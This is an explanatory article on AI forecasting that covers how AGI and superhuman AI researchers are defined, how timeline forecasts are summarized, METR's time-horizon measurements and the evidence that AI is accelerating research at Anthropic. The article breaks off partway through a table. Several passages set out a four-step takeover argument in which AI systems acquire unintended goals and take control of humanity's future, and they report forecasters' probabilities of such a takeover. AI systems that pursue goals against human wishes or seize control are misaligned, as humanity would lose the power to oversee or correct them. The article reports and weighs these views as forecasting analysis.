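# Why some forecasters doubt that AGI is near or that AI will take over, and why others are alarmed

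## What bearish and alarmed forecasters disagree about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can. Forecasters disagree about when AI companies will build it and whether AI systems would then take over, meaning gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Alarmed forecasters expect very capable AI within a few years and think it has a substantial chance of causing catastrophe. Bearish forecasters expect it later, or expect its effects to be slower or milder.

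Predicting when AGI will arrive takes different evidence from predicting whether AI will take over. Test scores, the speed of AI research and the rate at which businesses adopt new tools all bear on when AGI arrives. They have much less bearing on what goals an AI system would have, or on whether it could win a struggle with people who resisted it. A forecaster can therefore expect AGI in 2050 and think it will end badly, or expect it next year and think it will do as its owners ask.

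### What the dates refer to

Much of the apparent disagreement over dates comes from people dating different events. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes six: the arrival of an AI with some stated ability, its effects on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, the point when people no longer take part in AI research, a visible takeover, and the death of everyone. Years could pass between any two of these.

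Much of the current vocabulary for AI abilities comes from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the group's Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) roughly as AI good enough at AI research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. A SAR needs to be superb only at AI research, so it might be a mediocre lawyer. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets a higher bar for superintelligence, which must be much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

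People do not keep to these distinctions. The blogger Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, treats a forecast of TED-AI as a forecast of superintelligence, and Mowshowitz uses "superintelligence" broadly enough to include a SAR.

AGI is even harder to define. The most careful definition in recent use comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing survey of AI specialists, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts). In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much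 as the equivalent human labour. AGI counts as having arrived only when more than half of the panel agrees that it exists.

The panel's definition requires less skill than TED-AI, because a 90th-percentile accountant is not a top expert. But a company could build TED-AI and use it only internally, which would not meet the panel's definition because nobody could buy it. A system that was cheap to train but extremely expensive to run would also fail to meet it. So it isn't clear which milestone should come first, or how many years to add when converting one forecast into the other.

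Scott Alexander, a co-author of the AI Futures Project's best-known scenario, estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* how long it will take to get from AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under one year, 50% that it is under four, and 75% that it is under ten. Two forecasters whose dates are four years apart may therefore have the same view of the future, if one is predicting the first milestone and the other the second.

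Takeover also needs a definition. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave one at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him describing a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" on Earth, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he would still count it as a takeover, and a terrible one, if nobody did. Surveys about extinction or mass death therefore measure something different, which matters when comparing figures.

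### Median, mode and conditional forecasts

A forecast of a date usually spreads probability over many years, and people summarize it as a single year in different ways. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over later years and "never". The mode, or most likely year, is 2027. The median, the year by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, is 2030, because the total is 45% through 2029 and 55% through 2030. This forecaster can correctly say that 2027 is the most likely year, that AGI is about as likely as not by 2030, and that there is an 80% chance it will not arrive in 2027.

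A forecaster who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 may also see a 20% chance that governments or companies will halt AI development for long enough to rule that out. The whole 20% chance of AGI then falls within the 80% of futures without such a halt, so the chance of AGI in 2027 *if nobody halts development* is 20 ÷ 80, or 25%. The 25% is a conditional forecast, and it expresses the same belief as the unconditional 20%.

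Forecasts can be misread when a modal year, the single most likely one, is mistaken for a median. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI research becomes automated during 2027, and many readers took the title as the date by which the team thought AGI more likely than not. In a note added in November 2025, the team explained that 2027 was their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, a member of the team, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but that his median had moved later by the time they published. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and the *Independent* later compared the old mode with a new median and so overstated how far the team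 had moved.

In the LEAP survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does come by then, a median year of 2050. Shortening this to "experts expect AGI by 2050" drops the condition. A panelist who gave both answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40% (0.8 × 0.5). The experts' conditional forecast reaches 75% in 2065, which becomes 60% after including the chance of no AGI this century, so the year of even odds is between 2050 and 2065.

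Most of the alarming forecasts of November 2026 are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down. The forecasters often call for such a slowdown, as Lifland and colleagues do in the same post as their forecast. If a slowdown happens, 2027 could pass without a SAR and they would not have been wrong.

### The alarmed argument and where bearish forecasters leave it

In its simplest form the alarmed argument has four steps:

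1. AI automates AI research, until companies no longer need human researchers to improve their systems. Bearish forecasters think that AI will speed up parts of the job for years while people go on doing the rest.
2. Progress then accelerates, because each better AI is also better at making the next one. This loop goes by the name of an intelligence explosion. The usual denial is that cleverer software cannot carry the loop very far while computing power and data from the outside world remain scarce.
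3. The systems that come out of it have goals nobody intended. Against this, bearish forecasters expect AI to go on doing, by and large, what people ask of it.
4. Those systems gain control. Here the denial is that intelligence alone does not win power over governments and armies, which would react to early warnings.

Paul Christiano made a version of this argument in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). He thought it quite likely that people would lose the ability to control their AI systems at some point during a rapid intelligence explosion.

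Automation and acceleration are mostly claims about timing, while goals and control are claims about takeover. The usual alarmed conclusion, that takeover is coming soon, requires all four to be true, so a bearish forecaster needs to reject only one, and different forecasters reject different ones. Tadepalli's main objection falls between automation and acceleration. He argues that even if a SAR arrives in 2027, it is an open question whether a system superhuman at AI research would quickly lead to one superhuman at everything.

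Many who reject the alarmed forecasters' timetable still agree with them on a lot. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes a "responsible" scepticism, which he shares and also attributes to the psychologist Steven Pinker, the AI policy specialist Séb Krier and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. These sceptics accept that AI is improving fast and that nothing in principle stops machines from matching human abilities, but they doubt the speed and scale of the change that others predict. Williams divides the view they doubt into three claims: AI will soon improve itself, superintelligence will soon follow, and the world will change radically very shortly after that. None of these claims is about AI taking over, so someone could accept all three and still expect AI to go very well for humanity.

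### Four positions

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive and whether AI will take over can combine in four ways: AGI soon with takeover likely, soon with takeover unlikely, late with takeover likely, and late with takeover unlikely.

Kokotajlo is the clearest case of someone who expects AGI soon and takeover after it. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) had him debate Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027. He objected when Patel said he believed everyone would probably be dead in a couple of years. He said that unless AI companies slow down substantially, people will probably lose control and misaligned AIs (AIs whose goals conflict with human ones) will be in charge.

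The median LEAP expert expects AGI late and thinks catastrophe from it is unlikely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), that expert gave a 2% chance that, if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. Erdil also tends to expect later timelines, with a median of 2040 for full automation. He and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how kindly AIs would treat people if the AIs were far more numerous and capable. Yet they agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different, and that society needs a plan under either set of probabilities.

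It is harder to find a prominent person who has put numbers to the view that AGI is near and takeover unlikely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, often sounds as if he holds this view. Kokotajlo and colleagues quote him in early 2025 on "superintelligence in the true sense of the word" and a "glorious future". But those phrases don't give a probability, and in 2023 Altman signed a public statement that ranked extinction from AI among the world's most serious risks. The LEAP experts come closer, though only hypothetically. When they were asked to suppose that by 2030 AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks, their median chance of the same catastrophe by 2100 rose to 10%, so most would still expect no such disaster even if the alarmed forecasters were right about timing.

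That rise from 2% to 10% also shows that the two questions, though separate, are connected. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that this is because fast progress leaves governments and everyone else less time to adapt.

Among well-known figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares come closest to the view that AGI will arrive late but takeover is likely anyway. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They think nobody can predict when it will arrive, so they do not claim it will be late, but their conclusion would still hold if it were. A bearish timeline therefore does not answer their argument.

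### Forecasts as of early December 2026

Many new forecasts appeared in November 2026, most of them in response to a report on how fast AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Sentinel, a team of forecasters that watches for global catastrophes, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*). A single group date can hide wide disagreement. Earlier in the year, Sentinel gave individual medians of 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050.

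*Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, a Digg report of November 2026, gives the forecast of Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. He uses "Minimal AGI" to mean an AI agent that can do the kinds of mental work that people typically can.

Christiano gave his one-year estimates on Patel's podcast the week after the Toronto lectures. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he spoke as a private citizen and not for OpenAI's board. Christiano described the risk of AI takeover in the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", which gives only an order of magnitude and is less precise than the headline's "about 10%".

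The superforecasters' figures are the oldest here. They come from a tournament on existential risk that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. The tournament closed at the end of October, a month before ChatGPT was released. Its questions were about deaths caused by AI, not takeover as such.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, in Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | SAR, if no substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
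| AI Futures Project, in Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | TED-AI before 2028, on the same condition | 35–65% |
| Sentinel, in Croxton | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | 18 November 2026 | SAR in 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
| Mowshowitz | 18 November 2026 | Humanity loses control of the future during 2027 | Possible but unlikely; no figure |
| Shane Legg | 25 November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" before 2028 | Over 50%; provisionally 65% |
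| Tadepalli | 22 November 2026 | TED-AI by the end of 2027 | Not likely; no figure |
| Ege Erdil, in Patel | 27 November 2026 | Intelligence explosion driven by software alone, within three years | 10–20% |
| Ege Erdil, in Patel | 27 November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| LEAP experts, in Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 (80% likely) | Median 2050 |
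| LEAP superforecasters, in Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 (80% likely) | Median 2047 |
| Paul Christiano, in Patel | 16 November 2026 | Superintelligence within one year, if no slowdown | About 1 in 3 |
| Paul Christiano, in Patel | 16 November 2026 | Takeover within one year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Paul Christiano, Hinton Lectures, in Wells | November 2026 | Takeover within three years, if development goes as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |
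| LEAP experts, in Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | October 2022 (four years old) | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2.1% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | October 2022 (four years old) | Human extinction caused by AI, by 2100 | 0.38% |

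Only some of these forecasts conflict. Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project really disagree, because they are forecasting the same system by the same deadline, although a person at the project who says 35% also thinks TED-AI in 2027 is less likely than not. Mowshowitz and the project may differ by only a few percentage points on a SAR. Because Legg's milestone is the easiest to reach, his 65% is probably not the boldest forecast for 2027, though it looks that way.

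The disagreement about takeover is of a different kind. Some of it comes from wording, since AI systems could take control without killing a tenth of humanity, and some from the superforecasters having answered in 2022. But Christiano's estimate of about 50% covers three years, while the LEAP experts, who answered in mid-2026 and were told to assume rapid progress, gave 10% for the rest of the century. Differences in definition may explain some of that gap, but probably not most of it.

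## Whether test results show that AI can do real work

Forecasts that put AGI within a few years rely heavily on AI systems' time horizons, meaning the length of task they can complete at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates these horizons, measuring a task's length by the time a skilled person would need. The best models' horizons have grown exponentially since 2019. Many skeptical forecasters reply that METR's tasks are too unlike real work to support such forecasts, and since November 2026 the debate has also included figures from inside AI companies. Others think current methods lack something essential, in which case even excellent scores would not mean that AGI is near.

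### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the time horizon because AI models were improving fast on tests and nobody knew what the scores meant in practice. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

1. METR assembles tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a clear criterion of success that a computer can check.
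2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality tests.
3. It runs the AI on every task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. It fits a logistic curve, which predicts the AI's chance of success from the length of the task. The curve falls from nearly 100% on very short tasks to nearly zero on very long ones.
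5. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the length at which it crosses 80%.

If *h* is the 50% horizon and *t* is the length of a task, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take an AI with a 50% horizon of four hours and a *b* of 1. Its chance of success is 50% on a four-hour task, 80% on a one-hour task and 20% on a sixteen-hour task, so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. A smaller *b* makes the curve flatter and pulls the two horizons further apart.

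A two-hour horizon means that an AI succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The AI itself usually finishes several times faster. Its chance of success varies from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

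Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says that people who share METR's chart often imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR rejects that reading. It compares AI with a new hire or freelancer who knows nothing about the project, and an experienced employee would do the same work faster. METR also expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. AI performance dropped substantially when METR had the work judged as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

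### The latest values, and how far to trust them

| Model | METR's estimate published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About one working week |

The two figures for Claude, Anthropic's family of models, come from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the figure for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The rows are only roughly comparable because METR changed its set of tasks along the way. The rise from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 40 hours in fifteen months is about four doublings, or one every four months or a little less, which agrees with Faisal's figure of 3.6 months. METR originally estimated seven months, according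 to *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post that put the doubling time for 2025 models at about 3.5 months. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach a full working year around the middle of 2028.

The exact values are much less certain than the trend. To find where an AI starts to fail, METR needs tasks that the AI can't do, and METR has been running out of them. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By March, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, was describing the larger set as nearly saturated. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May METR was warning that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

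METR responded on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Timing experts on work that takes them weeks is slow and expensive, and Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. So METR can now find tasks that the best models fail, but it knows less about how long those tasks take people.

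In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much such errors matter with a reanalysis of METR's data that allowed for failed human attempts and uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less stable, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's harder tasks went to stronger people, which would distort the doubling time as well.

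Equal multiples of the time horizon may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. An AI therefore needs much less improvement to get from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. So part of the early growth required relatively little improvement, but this cannot explain the growth since GPT-5, which was all above 30 minutes.

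Companies might also train their models for the test. *How to game the METR plot*, another blog post, complains that only 14 tasks dominated discussion of AI in 2025, and that an AI company could inflate its result, even by accident, because METR publishes the topics. The larger task sets make the small number of tasks less of a problem, but a company could still inflate its result by training on the published topics.

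The tasks that call for judgement are probably the most informative part of the November update, although there are only a few of them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR to use, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Even so, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of claims about AI, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models did poorly on open-ended ones.

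### What happens inside AI companies

Two days before METR's update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave success rates for real tasks that the company's researchers had given to AI agents. In October the agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied greatly with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of models, but failed 75% of the time on complex code for running trained models.

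These rates are far below what one would expect from METR's chart. An AI with a 50% horizon of 40 hours should succeed at about 93% of three-hour tasks, if its curve has the same shape as in the four-hour example. OpenAI's agents managed about half that. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of two to four hours, whereas the 50% horizon on METR's tasks was 40 hours, ten to twenty times as long. This comparison assumes that the agents ran on something comparable to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI acknowledged that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones.

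The writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, has turned this kind of gap into a general objection. He compares METR-style horizons with company data at 80% success, as follows:

1. He takes a model that a company has reported on and finds its score on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests into a single scale.
2. He converts the score into the METR time horizon that usually goes with it.
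3. From the company's own data, he estimates the length of task at which its AI succeeds 80% of the time in real work.
4. He divides the METR-style horizon by the real one.

The ratio is 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, whose data come from the published description of its Gemini 4 Argon model. Using the curve in the *AI 2027* scenario instead gives ratios of 111 and 114. Faisal reports the real horizons behind these ratios as about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam also compares the companies with the best model available anywhere on 1 September 2026, to which he assigns an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes, lower than the 16 Faisal reports.

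Naam criticizes people who extend METR's trend line and read the result as a forecast of what AI will do at work. He does not accuse METR of hiding anything, and he credits it with trying to make its tests more realistic. METR's own caveats imply that such forecasts will overestimate AI, since real tasks are messier than test tasks and depend on more background knowledge. Naam adds an estimate of how large the error will be.

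### Three criticisms of Naam's comparison

In an addendum, Naam answers the criticisms that he used the wrong index, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies he looked at, and that some real tasks are impossible.

The worry about the index is fair. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no scale of AI ability has equal units as a thermometer does, so a conversion that works for weaker models may fail for stronger ones. But Naam's conversion can be checked against METR's direct measurement. Thirty-three times 12 to 16 minutes is roughly seven to nine hours at 80% success. If the 50% horizon is four times as long, as in the earlier example, it is 26 to 35 hours, which is close to the working week that METR found for GPT-6 Astra. The 33-fold ratio therefore doesn't seem to be an artefact of the index, but the 133-fold ratio might be. By the same reasoning, 26.7 hours at 80%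 success means more than 100 hours at 50%, and METR was reporting nothing close to that even in November.

It is harder to test whether Anthropic is far ahead, because it has not published comparable data. METR examined the company's internal evidence for a report on how much AI speeds up its research. That report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers. Naam calls this irresponsible. To close a 33-fold gap, Anthropic's agents would need to be about five doublings ahead of OpenAI's, or a year and a half at the recent pace. Such a lead would probably show in Anthropic's public models, but Opus 5.5 only just reached the bar on METR's test-design task. A smaller lead is quite possible, and it would mean that Naam's ratios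 make the industry's best agents look weaker than they are.

Impossible tasks do the most damage to his numbers. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea behind an experiment is wrong. METR tries to keep such tasks out of its set. In company data they put a ceiling on success at every length, and the 80% horizon is extremely sensitive to that ceiling. Return to the AI whose 50% horizon is four hours and whose 80% horizon is one hour:

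| Share of tasks that are impossible | Measured 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| 15% | 2 hours 48 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 20% or more | 2 hours 24 minutes or less | None, since success never reaches 80% on any task |

So when 15% of tasks are impossible, the same AI appears four times worse at the 80% level but only about 30% worse at the 50% level. This effect could be a large part of the reason for a horizon of 12 or 16 minutes.

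But impossible tasks can't account for everything. For them to explain OpenAI's 46% at two to four hours, about half of all tasks of that length would have to be impossible. That seems far too many, since researchers choose what to hand over and have no reason to waste their time. The gap of ten to twenty times at 50% success is probably the sounder estimate, and it is still large.

How much a gap like this affects timelines depends on whether it is growing. A fixed gap would only shift the trend to later dates. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 33 (five doublings) is a delay of about 18 months, and a factor of ten is a delay of about a year. A forecaster who expected AGI in 2028 based on METR's chart would move to 2029 or so, and would still think AGI is near.

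Naam says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or extensions of METR's chart would predict. But the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October. On a curve like the one in the example, that would lengthen the 50% horizon from a little under an hour to about two and a half hours, a doubling every four and a half months. That is slightly slower than METR's trend. Both findings could be true if agents can now finish many more long tasks but the share of short tasks they fail has fallen little.

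Company data have distortions too. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder work, which would hide some of the progress. Researchers may also learn which jobs suit an agent, which would exaggerate the progress. Seven months of data from one company are not enough to show whether agents' performance on real work is falling steadily further behind their test results.

### Whether current methods lack an essential ingredient

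Many researchers have doubted the assumption behind everything so far, that AI could reach AGI by getting steadily better at what it already does. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Scaling up means training bigger models on more data with more computing power.

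That result is now mainly of historical interest, partly because "current approaches" have changed. Companies now put far more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Newsroom America credits this method with driving the gains in coding and mathematics. Companies did need something besides scale, as some respondents said in early 2025, but they found it quickly, which weakens the argument that AGI is far away because something is missing. Still, The Decoder reported in a 2026 article about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 model that a growing number of researchers regard language models as a dead end and want new designs.

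Dwarkesh Patel made a more specific version of the argument in a June 2025 essay, where he argued that AI lacked the ability to learn on the job. An employee may be of little use in the first month but very valuable after six, having learned what the boss likes and understood their own mistakes. A language model does not improve this way, because each session begins with the same model even if the user has rewritten the instructions. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving the next pupil notes on what went wrong, a method by which nobody would learn to play, however good the notes were. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032.

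Patel's argument fits the later evidence rather well. AI does best on METR's tasks, which require no prior knowledge of a project. It does worse on the tasks that OpenAI's researchers hand over to it, many of which presumably require knowledge that people build up over months. METR compares the models it tests to a new hire, and Patel thinks the problem is that they stay at that level.

Yet Mowshowitz reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, though he had earlier given only even odds that AI would have a single human-like ability by 2032. This doesn't show that the 2025 argument was wrong. An AI company might find a way for models to learn on the job, or might make this unnecessary by giving them longer memories and better notes. Alarmed forecasters stress that AI good enough at research could also work out how to add the missing ability itself. In that case, a gap in AI's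 abilities delays AGI only if it also stops AI from doing AI research. It may be doing so for now, since Owen (2026) says in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that early results from a test by the research group Epoch AI point to "no".

Mathematical results from 2026 are the best evidence against the broader claim that AI only rearranges what people already know. In November AI helped to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which had been perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. OpenAI has also announced results on long-standing problems in geometry, cryptography and the theory of computation. Generations of mathematicians had failed to find these answers. It is now very hard to claim that current methods cannot produce original ideas or sustain a long and difficult argument.

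But mathematics is nearly ideal for these methods. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a suitable formal language, so a model can make a huge number of attempts and learn from each. Apart from published mathematics, the statement of the problem contains nearly everything a solver needs to know. Nobody has to guess what a client wants or wait two years to find out whether a decision was wise. People had also already identified the Riemann hypothesis as important, whereas choosing what to work on is often a researcher's hardest decision. An AI could prove the hypothesis without having the ability that Patel's 2025 argument was about.

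It is unclear how much of the progress on checkable work carries over to other work. Some of it evidently does, since OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks and Opus 5.5 improved at designing tests. But neither result shows an AI learning a job, because the gains could have come from newer models. A direct test would keep the same model in one job for six months and measure whether it improved as an employee does.

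## Whether AI-run research will speed itself up

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from inside Anthropic. On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how fast the company was improving its models and how much of that speed was due to AI. Several of the forecasts made later that month rely heavily on this assessment.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied records of test scores, training computing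 power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for analysing the data. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

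That figure depends a good deal on how one analyzes the data. Other methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested two possible reasons for the lower number. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that public models alone could suggest a single jump, when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, and otherwise no change of pace. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made the single-jump explanation hard to defend. A jump would bring every later milestone forward by the same few months, whereas a lasting increase in pace would bring distant milestones forward by more.

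METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, though other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause. People were still running the research with AI's help, since AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

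Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about it. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

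METR's judgement is worth taking seriously partly because the result surprised people who knew the subject well. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Anthropic has a formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". To meet it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI has automated research. In its filing to go public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, found it plausible that Anthropic's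 July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

### From twice the pace to a 1.7-fold speed-up

The AI Futures Project estimated from METR's figures that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. The arithmetic is short. A pace of 1.9 is an increase of 0.9 over the old rate, and if AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, then

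speed-up from AI = 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

Lifland and colleagues introduce their estimate with METR's rounder statement that progress was "about twice" as fast. Taking that as exactly 2 would give 1.8, so their 1.7 fits the measured 1.9 better. One could also suppose that the causes multiply each other instead of adding up, in which case the answer is 1.9 to the power of 0.8, or 1.67. Both methods round to 1.7. The inputs are much less certain than the method:

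| Pace relative to before | AI's share of the increase | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 (METR's estimate) | 80% | 1.72 |
| 1.5 (bottom of the interval) | 80% | 1.40 |
| 2.8 (top of the interval) | 80% | 2.44 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 80% | 1.32 |
| 1.9 | 50% | 1.45 |

A speed-up of 1.7 is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, and it surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%. Such an improbable result suggests that either the model or the measurement is wrong. The AI Futures Project concluded that its model was wrong. Someone with less faith in the AECI, or in the guess of 80%, has reason to revise their forecast less.

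### How the AI Futures Project gets to 2027

The group then used several methods to estimate when a SAR, an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers, will arrive.

| Method | Main assumption | Arrival of SAR |
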